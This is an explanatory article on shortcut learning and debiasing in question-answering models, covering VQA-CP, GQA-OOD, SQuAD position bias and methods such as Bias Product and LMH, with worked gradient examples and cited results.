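# In-distribution accuracy and out-of-distribution robustness in debiased question-answering models

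## Two question-answering tasks and the tests that shift their answers

Question answering is the machine-learning task of answering a written question from a given context. Visual question answering (VQA) uses an image as the context. Extractive question answering uses a passage of text, and the answer is a span of that passage. Models for both tasks score well on standard test sets, but part of that accuracy comes from regularities in the training data rather than from the image or passage. For example, if "tennis" is the usual answer to training questions that begin "What sport is", a model can answer "tennis" to every such question regardless of the image and often be right. A shortcut is a regularity like this one, which predicts the answer without the reasoning the task requires.

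Debiasing is training or inference that reduces a model's use of a shortcut. It raises accuracy on test data where the shortcut fails, but often lowers it where the shortcut works. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, measured both effects for LMH, a debiasing method for VQA. Accuracy rose from 39.79% to 52.01% on a test set with shifted answers and fell from 63.42% to 56.35% on a test set without the shift. In much of the later research, the goal is to keep the gain while avoiding the loss.

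### Both tasks as classification

A VQA model usually takes an image and a question and returns one score for each answer in a fixed list. Developers fill the list with the most frequent answers in the training data. The models that Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, compared chose among either 1,000 or 3,000 answers. (There is also a generative form of the task, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Visual Question Answering*, set apart from this one: the model writes its answer token by token.)

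The softmax function turns the K scores z_1, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Cross-entropy then measures how badly these probabilities fit the right answer c. For a single example the loss is −log p_c, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset. If three possible answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first answer is right and 2.41 if the third is.

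The derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the model's probability for answer k, and y_k is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A training step therefore raises the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p_k and lowers every other score in proportion to its p_k. An example that the model already answers correctly with high confidence has almost no effect. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities, confidence in the right answer lowers it equally whether the model relies on the question's wording or the image.

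VQA is slightly more complicated because ten people answer each question and do not always agree. The training target is therefore a list of graded scores, and several answers can be partly right. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe a standard baseline that uses binary cross-entropy in place of softmax. The model's score z for each answer goes through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the loss treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no decision. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *MUTANT*, write the VQA loss with softmax.

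In extractive question answering, the classes are token positions in the passage. For a passage of n tokens, the model produces two softmax distributions over the n positions, one for the start of the answer and one for its end, and the training loss combines a cross-entropy term for each. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, credit the popularity of this design to its small prediction space, which grows only with the length of the passage. Class 17 means the seventeenth token, whatever word is there, so the training signal consists of positions.

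### The baseline models

A baseline model is the same network with ordinary cross-entropy training and no debiasing. Five networks recur in this role, all of them from 2019 or earlier:

- UpDn, also called BUTD, is a VQA network that Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, introduced. An object detector picks out the salient objects in the image ("bottom-up"), and the network then weights them according to the question ("top-down"), as *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) explains.
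- S-MRL is a VQA network that Niu and Zhang, in their *Appendix for "Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering"* (2021), describe as a simplified version of MUREL, an earlier network for relational reasoning.
- BiDAF is an extractive model with attention in both directions between the question and the passage.
- BERT is a Transformer, a network built on attention, with pretraining on large amounts of text before it learns to answer questions.
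- XLNet is another pretrained Transformer, but it encodes the relative positions of tokens.

### What an out-of-distribution test changes

A test is in-distribution (ID) when the relation between questions, contexts and answers is the same in the test data as in the training data, as happens when examples are randomly assigned to the two sets. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the test's designers have deliberately changed this relation. Teney and colleagues add that the change should concern features irrelevant to the task. In VQA, for example, the common answers to "What color is the …" may differ between training and test, but the way to find the color of a plate stays the same.

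The OOD tests described here mostly change which answers or answer positions are common, a narrower shift than the term may suggest. They do not introduce new kinds of image, another language or harder reasoning.

### VQA v2

The first large VQA dataset, VQA v1, has about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 questions, with ten human answers to each question. Goyal and colleagues found that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of its questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is correct for 39% of those that begin "How many". They built VQA v2 to weaken such language priors by giving each question a second image with a different answer.

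Crowd workers saw the question, its original answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, as selected by a vision network. They picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

The balancing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable neighbour for 22% of the questions, often because the alternative is rare (a banana that is not yellow). For about 9% of the questions, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Still, the entropy of the answers within a question type, a measure of how evenly they spread, rose by 56% on average. The remaining prior is much the same in VQA v2's training and test sets, which is why researchers use the dataset as the ID benchmark.

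### VQA-CP v1 and v2

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced the VQA-CP ("changing priors") datasets, in which the priors differ between training and test. They rearranged the training and validation data of VQA v1 and v2 in two steps, adding no new questions or images.

First they pooled the data and grouped the examples by question type (the first few words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is in the same group as "What color is the plate?" with "white", but the dog question with "black" is in a different group. Then they used a greedy procedure to assign whole groups to the training or test set. It put one group into the test set, found the unassigned group that covered the most test words still missing from the training set, put that group into training, and repeated these steps until the test set held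 about a third of the data. All remaining groups went into training. Covering the missing words keeps the test from becoming a test of unfamiliar vocabulary. In v2, 99.01% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions.

The training and test sets of VQA-CP v2 share most of their images. The training set has about 121,000 images and the test set about 98,000, but both are drawn from only about 124,000 images, so at least 95,000 must appear in both.

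VQA-CP is built so that no combination of question type and correct answer occurs in both the training and test sets. A guesser that always gives the most common training answer for the question type should therefore score zero. Agrawal and colleagues measured 8.39% on VQA-CP v1 and 8.76% on v2, against 35.13% and 32.06% on the original datasets, and they attribute the nonzero scores to disagreement among the annotators. This disagreement probably matters because questions are grouped by a single answer each, while scoring also gives credit for answers that only a few annotators chose. Teney and colleagues describe the training and test distributions as approximate inverses of each other, meaning that an answer that dominates a question type in training is rare for it in the test set. Methods can exploit this regularity, which is one of several problems with how researchers have used the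 benchmark.

### GQA-OOD

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, changed the evaluation but not the training data. They started from GQA, a dataset of questions generated automatically from structured descriptions of photographs. GQA sorts its questions into "local groups" by object as well as wording, so questions about the color of roses and the color of violets can have separate answer distributions. Red is a common answer for roses but a rare one for violets.

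The construction keeps only groups with uneven answer distributions. For each group, it divides the entropy of the answer distribution by log d, the entropy if all d possible answers were equally common, and keeps the group if the result is below 0.9. Within each remaining group, an answer belongs to the tail if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer, and to the head otherwise.

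Suppose a group has 20 questions, whose answers are red (12), white (5), yellow (2) and blue (1). The normalised entropy is about 0.75, so the group stays. The average count per answer is 5 and the limit is 6, so red is in the head and the other three answers are in the tail.

Accuracy on the tail is the OOD score, and accuracy on all the selected questions is the ID score. Because the training set is unchanged, one trained model gives both scores. The shift is milder than in VQA-CP, since tail answers are rare in training but not deliberately excluded. On the smaller of the two GQA-OOD test sets, Kervadec and colleagues measured UpDn's accuracy at 49.1% on the head and 42.1% on the tail. UpDn's accuracy is more than 23 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2.

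### SQuAD by answer position

For extractive question answering, the usual source is SQuAD, a set of questions on text passages with 87,599 training examples. Ko and colleagues divided these examples by k, the number of the sentence that contains the answer. The answer is in the first sentence in 28,263 examples, the second in 20,593, the third in 15,567, the fourth in 10,379, and a later sentence in 12,610. These counts total 187 fewer than the full set. Position bias is the shortcut of choosing a span because of where it appears in the passage, and a model trained only on examples with k = 1 can easily learn it.

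The test questions come from SQuAD's development set. For a model trained only on questions answered in the first sentence, test questions of that kind are ID and all others are OOD. Having fewer training examples could lower accuracy by itself, so Ko and colleagues also trained comparison models on a random sample of 28,263 examples.

This skew is artificial. About a third of SQuAD's answers lie in the first sentence in both the training and development data, so training on the full dataset does not involve such an extreme skew.

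| Benchmark | Training data | ID test questions | OOD test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 with VQA-CP v2 | about 444,000 questions (VQA v2) and 438,000 (VQA-CP v2), in separate runs | about 214,000 (VQA v2 validation) | about 220,000 (VQA-CP v2 test) |
| GQA-OOD, validation | GQA training set, unchanged | 51,045 (all) | 17,163 (tail) |
| GQA-OOD, test | GQA training set, unchanged | 2,796 (all) | 1,063 (tail) |
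| SQuAD, k = 1 | 28,263 questions | 3,637 | 6,933 |

The "separate runs" in the first row matter when interpreting VQA results because a method's ID and OOD figures normally come from two copies of the network, each trained on its own training set.

### The scores

VQA accuracy gives partial credit based on how many of the ten annotators gave the model's answer. The official script leaves out each annotator in turn, computes min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of remaining annotators who gave that answer, and averages the ten results. An answer scores 0.3 if one annotator gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. Researchers usually report the average for all questions and separately for yes/no, number and other questions. GQA has one correct answer per question, so its accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

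SQuAD uses two scores. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predicted spans that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction). If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model returns "physicist Marie Curie", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

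To put ID and OOD accuracy into one figure, Niu and Zhang take their harmonic mean (HM), 2ab/(a + b) for an ID score a and an OOD score b. Their UpDn baseline has 63.42 on VQA v2 and 39.79 on VQA-CP v2:

HM = 2 × 63.42 × 39.79 / (63.42 + 39.79) = 48.90

The ordinary average would be 51.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score and responds more to changes in it. Here, one more point of OOD accuracy adds 0.75 to the HM, while one more point of ID accuracy adds only 0.29. LMH has an ID accuracy of 56.35 and an OOD accuracy of 52.01, which gives an HM of 54.09. By this measure it is a clear improvement, despite losing seven points of ID accuracy. Someone who expects the test data to resemble the training data would rank the two models in the opposite order.

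## How models learn to answer from wording or position

The training loss helps explain UpDn's low score on VQA-CP v2. Cross-entropy changes each answer's score in proportion to p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the label. Early in training, a network can shrink this difference for most questions without using the image.

### From the gradient to the answer frequencies

Take all training questions that begin "What color is the", and suppose the network has so far learned to recognize only this opening. It then returns the same probabilities p_k for all of them. The average of the labels y_k over these questions is f_k, the share of them with answer k, so the average gradient on the score of answer k is

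p_k − f_k

This is zero for every answer only when the network's probabilities equal the answer frequencies.

Suppose the answer is white for 80% of the questions, red for 10% and blue for 10%, and the network starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. The average gradient is −0.47 for white and +0.23 for each of the others. Training moves a score against its gradient, so white rises and the others fall until the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average loss drops from 1.10 to 0.64, and the network reaches 80% accuracy without using the image. If the test set is 10% white, 80% red and 10% blue, the same network has an accuracy of 10% and a loss of 2.09, both worse than uniform guessing.

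At this point the average gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual questions are not. A question with the answer red has a gradient of +0.8 on the score for white and −0.9 on the score for red, while a question with the answer white has −0.2 on the score for white. These gradients cancel as long as the network cannot tell the questions apart. An image feature that differs between them can lower the loss further, and a network that read every color correctly could bring it close to zero. The shortcut therefore does not minimize cross-entropy, but it is usually available sooner. A perfect ready-made detector of white objects would receive a gradient of −0.53 at the start, slightly stronger than the −0.47 for the question's opening words. But real networks have to find the right object and its color among many image features, whereas the opening words are the same every time.

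The shortcut also weakens the signal for learning anything else. Once "white" has a probability of 0.8, the gradient on its score for each question with that answer has a magnitude of 0.2 instead of 0.67, so much of the remaining gradient comes from the 20% of questions with other answers. *Adaptive Loose Optimization for Robust Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that training also keeps strengthening the link between words and answer after the prediction is right. Among 3,129 candidate answers, a probability of 0.3 may be enough to make "red" the prediction, but the gradient on its score is still −0.7.

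The argument also holds for binary cross-entropy, whose gradient has the same form. In extractive question answering, f_k is the share of answers that start (or end) at token k. If no answer lies beyond the first sentence, the average gradient on later positions is p_k, so training lowers the scores of those positions whatever the passage contains.

### Evidence for language priors

*VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced VQA v1, compared predictors with and without access to the image:

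| Predictor | Sees the image | Accuracy on VQA v1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | no | 29.66 |
| Most common answer for the question type | no | 37.54 |
| Bag-of-words model | no | 48.09 |
| Two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network) | no | 50.39 |
| The same LSTM with image features | yes | 57.75 |
| People | no | 40.81 |
| People | yes | 83.30 |

The bag-of-words model receives only the common words in the question and information about its first three words, yet it comes within ten points of the best model that uses the image. For questions that begin "How many", accuracy was lower with image features (40.33%) than without them (43.78%). Image features did help with "What color" questions, raising accuracy from 33.37% to 43.53%.

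People who could not see the image scored lower than the question-only models. On yes/no questions, they scored 67.60%, below the 70.81% achieved by always answering "yes". The models probably did better because they had learned how often each answer occurs in the dataset, which people can't work out from common sense. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) found the same pattern on DAQUAR, an earlier dataset, where people without the image scored 7.86%, a question-only model 17.15%, and the best model with the image 19.43%.

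Some of these frequencies arise because annotators were looking at the image when they wrote the questions, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one. As a result, Goyal and colleagues note, answering "yes" to every VQA v1 question that begins "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%. Other openings favor "no", which is the right answer to 69% of questions that begin "Is the man standing". Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the whole dataset would therefore not remove priors tied to a question's opening words.

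High question-only accuracy proves that the shortcut exists in the data, but not that a model with access to the image relies on it. Evidence for that comes from changing the test. Goyal and colleagues trained MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, on VQA v1. It scored 60.36% on VQA v1 and 54.22% on the balanced VQA v2. Retraining on an equally large sample of balanced data raised the VQA v2 score to 56.08%, while a question-only model gained 0.07 points from the same change. So at least part of MCB's drop came from what it had learned from the unbalanced data. The rest may have occurred because VQA v2 pairs very similar images, which makes its questions harder.

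VQA-CP v2 produces much larger drops. Niu and Zhang's UpDn lost more than 23 points on it, and Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, report almost the same drop, from 65.56% to 41.53%. Among the older models that Agrawal and colleagues tested, MCB fell from 59.71% to 36.33%, and a simpler network without attention fell from 51.61% to 19.73%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that stronger visual processing limits the drop.

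The yes/no results are the clearest sign of reliance on priors. None of the five trained models exceeded 41.01% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2, though random guessing would score about 50%. Failure to understand the image would not by itself produce scores this low; the models lean towards the answer that was common in training. The cause is less certain for other questions, because when an answer is rare in training, the network also has fewer examples of what it looks like.

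### Question endings

Most work on language priors concerns the opening words of a question. Peng and colleagues split each question into its opening ("what color is") and its ending ("the flower"), and tested which part was enough for a correct answer. In one test they trained models on full questions and tested them on one part, and in another they did the reverse.

On VQA-CP v2, UpDn trained on full questions scored 21.70% when given only the openings of questions and 28.75% when given only the endings. When trained on endings alone, it scored 42.30% on full questions, slightly above the 41.53% it scored when trained on full questions. Peng and colleagues conclude that endings contribute more to the bias than openings do.

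That conclusion is too strong for the models that see the image. An ending such as "the flower" directs a network to part of the image, so a correct answer from the ending may come from legitimate use of the image. The question-only model avoids this problem, but its results on VQA v2 are mixed. When trained on one part of the question, it scored 35.68% with endings and 33.33% with openings. When trained on full questions and tested on one part, it scored 25.90% with endings and 31.73% with openings. Endings clearly carry a shortcut, but it is not clearly stronger than the one in openings.

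Visual question-answering models can often answer correctly without normal word order. UpDn kept 66.4% of its correct answers on VQA v2 when Peng and colleagues reversed the order of the words in the questions. They also trained LXMERT, a pretrained vision-language Transformer, on questions with the ending moved to the front. Its accuracy on normally worded VQA-CP v2 questions rose from 43.29% to 53.66%, while its accuracy on VQA v2 barely changed. Most of the gain was on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 46.37% to 75.21%. Accuracy on "other" questions rose by less than two points.

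### Position bias in extractive models

Ko and colleagues trained three extractive models on the SQuAD examples with first-sentence answers and on several comparison sets. The F1 scores below are for the whole SQuAD development set:

| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 examples | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 examples with first-sentence answers | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
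| The same, with passages cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

Training on the random sample lowers BERT's score by less than four points, so the smaller amount of data explains little of the fall to 37.48. BERT scores 85.81 on development questions with first-sentence answers but only 12.12 on the rest. XLNet does somewhat better but still scores 43 points lower than it does with the random sample.

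Cutting each training passage to its first sentence restores most of the performance, even though the model then sees no later sentences in training. Lack of practice with later positions therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss. In the full passages, every later position is a wrong answer in every example, so training keeps lowering its score. Truncation removes those positions from the softmax, so the model never learns to avoid them. Ko and colleagues explain this in terms of relative position, since the answers no longer occupy only the front of the input once the passage is cut.

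Shuffling keeps all the sentences but moves the one with the answer to a random place. BERT's score recovers to 81.90, which shows that the same questions and answers can teach a model to read the rest of a passage. Ko and colleagues do not propose either change as a remedy. Finer biases, such as the position of a word within its sentence, could remain, and a model cannot learn to reason across sentences that are missing or out of order.

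Ko and colleagues also looked for the bias inside BERT. At each word position, they measured the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and its hidden representation to estimate how much information about the word each layer preserves. In the last layer of the model trained on first-sentence answers, similarity was higher at the front of the passage than in a normally trained BERT, and it dropped after the first few tokens. The rank correlation between these similarities and the output scores was also much higher in the biased model, especially in the last few layers. They infer that the biased model's predictions depend heavily on the first few words.

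The unevenness may be more a symptom than a cause. When they added a training penalty to even out the similarities, F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose only from 12.12 to 15.72. (Their more successful methods train BERT together with a model of the answer positions.)

The bias also appears when training answers come from later sentences, but it weakens further into the passage. BERT scored 43.14 on the development set when trained only on second-sentence answers, and 66.69 when trained on answers from the fifth sentence onwards, despite having fewer examples. Sentence lengths vary, so the fifth sentence does not start at the same token in every passage. On NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google search queries, BERT showed the bias both when trained only on first-sentence answers, where it scored 56.79, and when trained only on all other answers, where it scored 49.59. It scored 78.79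 with the full training set.

### Distance from shared words

Shuffling sentences does not change where an answer stands within its sentence. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied a shortcut of this finer kind, relative position bias. They call a word that occurs in both the question and the context an overlapping word. For an answer that runs from word s to word e, an overlapping word at position j has the relative position

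- j − s if it comes before the answer,
- 0 if it is inside the answer,
- j − e if it comes after the answer.

An example's relative position d is the signed distance in words between the answer and the nearest passage word that also appears in the question. In one SQuAD example, the question is how often a magazine is published, and the passage contains the phrase "is released twice a year". The answer is "twice", and the nearest overlapping word is "is", two words earlier, so d = −2. A model can exploit relative position by finding words from the question in the passage and choosing a span at the usual distance from them.

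Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on subsets of SQuAD with restricted values of d. When trained only on negative values, BERT scored 88.38 F1 on questions with d = −1, compared with 90.25 when trained on all of SQuAD. On questions with d = 1, it scored 71.62, compared with 92.49. The smaller training set is unlikely to have caused this large drop, since F1 fell by less than 2 points at d = −1. Training on d = 0 alone caused a larger drop, from 81.43 to 52.88 on questions with d of 3 or more.

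Relative position may also matter when training examples are not deliberately selected. BERT trained on all of SQuAD scores above 90 when the nearest overlapping word is one or two words away, but only about 82 when it is three or more away. Most training examples have relative positions near zero, so this pattern is consistent with a learned preference for short distances. However, longer distances may also make questions harder, and the full-data result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

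### Which shortcuts models learn first

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built each pair of questions from a single SQuAD example. One version can be answered with a shortcut, and the other requires the skill that the shortcut replaces. In one dataset, the passage in the harder version names several entities of the right type, so the model must match a paraphrased question to the right sentence. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentences with competing entities, so the model can answer a "who" question by finding the only person. A second dataset uses word overlap between the question and the answer sentence as the shortcut.

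BERT needed less training and less capacity to learn the shortcut versions than the harder ones. On the first dataset, it reached 90% F1 on the training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut versions and 350 with the harder versions. When Lai and colleagues masked units in its last hidden layer, it needed 96 unmasked units to reach 91% on the shortcut versions and 384 on the harder versions.

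Lai and colleagues then mixed the two versions in different proportions. BiDAF's F1 on harder test questions fell from 69% with no shortcut versions in the training data to 55% when they made up 90% of it. The shortcut versions still contained the paraphrase, so the model could have learned the harder skill from them too, but it could answer them without it. Scores on shortcut questions rose steeply over the first few hundred training steps, and the gap to the harder questions widened. With 10% shortcut versions, the gap peaked at 27 points and later shrank to 24, while with 90% it stayed large. Lai and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent taking the easiest way to reduce the overall loss. As in the three-color example, once the model has fitted the shortcut questions, the few unsolved ones provide too little gradient to change how it answers.

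Shortcuts also compete with each other. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa trained BERT and RoBERTa, a Transformer of the same design with different pretraining, on examples where three shortcuts all gave the right answer:

- the answer is in the first sentence;
- it is in the sentence with the longest word sequence in common with the question;
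- it is the only entity of the type the question asks for.

The models were tested on questions where only one of the three shortcuts worked. On both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, they scored highest throughout training where only the position shortcut worked. They also relied on the other two shortcuts, scoring higher where either of those worked alone than where none did.

To explain the preference, Shinoda and colleagues plotted the training loss around models that had each learned one shortcut. The loss was lower around the model that had learned the position shortcut, and it changed less when the weights shifted slightly. These plots show only two random directions among millions of weights, so the researchers also measured description length. This is the number of bits needed to encode the answers when a model trains on growing portions of the data and predicts each next portion. A shortcut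 that needs fewer bits is easier to learn. For BERT on NaturalQuestions, the position shortcut needed 6.28 kilobits, compared with 12.24 for word matching and 11.76 for type matching. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, however, word matching needed fewer bits than position.

Finally, they trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD examples and varied the share on which a shortcut fails. For the position shortcut, BERT scored equally well on questions where it works and where it fails when 70% of the training answers lay outside the first sentence. The share in the full SQuAD training set is close to that, at about 68%. This may be why BERT trained on all of SQuAD shows no visible position bias in Ko and colleagues' results, with an F1 of 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest.

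For word matching and type matching, almost no mixture closed the gap. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are harder to learn need more counterexamples, and that changing the data may not be enough to remove them. But equal scores may be the wrong target for these two shortcuts, because a question that shares few words with its answer sentence, or has several candidate answers of the right type, is probably harder even for a model that uses no shortcut.

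## Training against a model of the shortcut

Instead of adding counterexamples, researchers can leave the training data alone and change how much the network gains from using the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this in two stages. They first train a bias-only model that sees only the shortcut. For VQA-CP v2, this is the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". They then train the main model on the same data, but compute the loss from a combination of the two models' predictions. At test time they use only the main model.

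The bias-only model already supplies the common answers, so the main model has to learn something else to lower the loss much further. The developer must know the shortcut in advance but in principle needs no examples from the shifted test set.

### Reweighting

The simplest use of a bias-only model is to give each training example a weight. If b_c is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right answer c, the loss for the example becomes

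−(1 − b_c) log p_c

In the earlier example of color questions, white is the answer to 80% of them, and red and blue to 10% each. A bias-only model that has learned these frequencies outputs b = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Questions with the answer white then get a weight of 0.2, and the others get 0.9. This weakens the prior but doesn't remove it. White still accounts for 47% of the total weight, so a network that recognizes only the opening words would settle on probabilities of about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26.

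Reweighting also helps little when the shortcut rules out wrong answers without identifying the right one. Clark and colleagues built such a case from a three-label task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). They prefixed the second sentence with a token that named the right label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model therefore gives each of the other two labels about 50%, so nearly every example gets the same weight. Accuracy on a test set with random tokens was 68.06% with ordinary training, 70.36% with reweighting and 77.33% with the next method, Bias Product.

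### Bias Product

Bias Product multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The training loss is −log p̂_c, and its gradient with respect to the main model's score for answer k is p̂_k − y_k. This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with p̂ in place of p.

Suppose the main model starts with a probability of 1/3 for each color. Multiplying by b gives p̂ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The gradient on the correct answer's score is then −0.2 if the answer is white and −0.9 if it is red, compared with −0.67 in both cases without the bias-only model. The network therefore learns less from questions that the shortcut answers correctly and more from the exceptions.

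The gradient averaged over all the color questions is p̂_k − f_k, where f_k is the share of questions with answer k. Here it is zero for every color from the first step, so a network that recognizes only the opening words learns nothing from these questions and keeps its uniform probabilities. A ready-made detector of white objects still receives a gradient of −0.16. If 80% of the test answers are red, the network that recognizes only the opening words has a loss of 1.10 instead of 2.09.

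Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic justification. Write x_b for the part of the input that carries the shortcut and x_r for the rest. If x_b and x_r are independent once the answer c is known, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

The bias-only model supplies p(c | x_b), so fitting the product to the data should leave the main model with p(c | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. (They leave out p(c), partly because in VQA they want to remove the overall answer frequencies as well.)

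The independence assumption often fails. In another version of the three-label task, a second token shows whether the first one is informative or random, but the bias-only model receives only the first. The main model learns to use the second token to detect when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong, and to cancel that model's contribution. At test time that contribution is absent, so the main model gives too little probability to the label that the first token names, an average of 22.5% compared with about 33% for an unbiased model.

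### Learned-Mixin and the entropy penalty

Learned-Mixin lets the main model decide, for each example, how much the bias-only model counts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The factor g(x) is computed from the main model's last hidden layer h as g(x) = log(1 + exp(w·h)), where w is a learned vector. Because g(x) is always positive, the model cannot reverse the bias. The method is the same as Bias Product when g = 1 and ordinary training when g = 0. When g = 2, the color prior of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) sharpens to about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). If the main model starts with uniform predictions, the gradient on the right answer's score is only −0.03 when that answer is white, compared with −0.98 when it is red.

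In the task with the second token, g was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random, and about 1.9 otherwise. The label indicated by the random token received an average probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased value.

The extra freedom has a drawback. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero, which produces the same p̂ and therefore the same loss. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add an entropy penalty:

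R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

H is the entropy, which is highest for a uniform distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the color prior, H is 1.10 at g = 0, 0.64 at g = 1 and 0.16 at g = 2, so keeping g large reduces the penalty. Learned-Mixin with this penalty is called LMH.

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on VQA-CP v2 and two extractive tests. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model for this test scores sentences by the words they share with the question. For TriviaQA-CP, the researchers removed questions about one kind of entity, here locations, from the training set and tested on questions of that kind. The bias-only model for this test receives as input only which tokens are names of people, places and so on.

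| Training | VQA-CP v2, accuracy | Adversarial SQuAD, F1 | TriviaQA-CP (locations), exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.18 | 42.54 | 41.23 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 41.55 | 40.14 |
| Bias Product | 39.93 | 47.17 | 44.42 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.69 | 42.25 | 41.15 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 51.84 | 47.77 |

Before this, the best results on VQA-CP v2 with UpDn-type networks and no change to the data came from adversarial training. An adversary learns to predict the answer from the main model's encoding of the question, while the encoder learns to make that prediction hard. Two such methods scored 41.17% and 42.33%, far below LMH.

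Without the penalty, Learned-Mixin has no useful effect on the extractive tests because g falls toward zero. Its average gain on Adversarial SQuAD was 0.13 points, compared with 5.16 for LMH. On VQA-CP v2, g stays large enough without the penalty, though adding it still improves the score by more than three points. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, so the LMH scores are probably somewhat too high.

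Learned-Mixin seems to get its gain mainly by suppressing the gradient from examples that the shortcut gets right. In the VQA-CP training set, the usual answer to "How many" questions is 2. The value of g was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer is 2, and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer is 17. The first question therefore contributes almost no gradient, while the second trains the network almost as usual. Bias Product, with g fixed at 1, only partly suppresses the gradient from examples the shortcut gets right, which may be why it gains less than a point. On the test data, g had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expected accuracy of the bias-only model.

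The formulas above use softmax, but the VQA network scores each answer with its own sigmoid, so Clark and colleagues treat each answer as a separate two-class problem. This amounts to adding g(x) log(b/(1 − b)) to the answer's score before the sigmoid.

### A prior over answer positions

For position bias, the bias-only model does not have to be a network. Ko and colleagues count where the answers lie in the training data and use the counts directly. When every training answer is in the first sentence, their sentence-level prior sets log b to 1 for each token of the first sentence and to 0 for every other token. They combine it with the main model's start and end predictions through Bias Product or Learned-Mixin, and use the main model alone at test time. These are the F1 scores on test questions with answers outside the first sentence:

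| Training on first-sentence answers | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.34 | 12.12 | 16.77 |
| Bias Product | 4.48 | 18.73 | 39.93 |
| Learned-Mixin | 60.77 | 79.79 | 77.65 |

The large gap between the two methods follows from the choice of log b. A difference of 1 in log b changes the odds between a first-sentence token and a later one by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With Learned-Mixin, g averaged 7.42 during BERT's training, and at that value the factor is e^7.42, or about 1,670.

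In a passage of 150 tokens, 30 of them in the first sentence, a main model that starts with equal probabilities gives the 120 later tokens a combined probability of 0.80. In ordinary training, the gradient pushes all of their scores down. Bias Product reduces the combined probability to 0.60, so most of that gradient remains. With g = 7.42, the combined probability is only 0.002, so the main model gets little training signal that the later tokens are always wrong.

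A true log-probability would have removed them completely, since the log of zero is minus infinity. Training would then resemble cutting each passage to its first sentence, except that the network would still read the full passage. Cutting the passages restored BERT to 81.18 F1 on the whole development set, while Learned-Mixin reaches 81.64.

LMH's entropy penalty made little difference here. Raising g lowers the loss on every training example, so g does not collapse. The derivative of the loss with respect to g is the expected value of log b under p̂ minus log b for the right answer. With the sentence-level prior, this equals the share of p̂ in the first sentence minus 1, which is never positive. In VQA, raising g increases the loss whenever the common answer is wrong.

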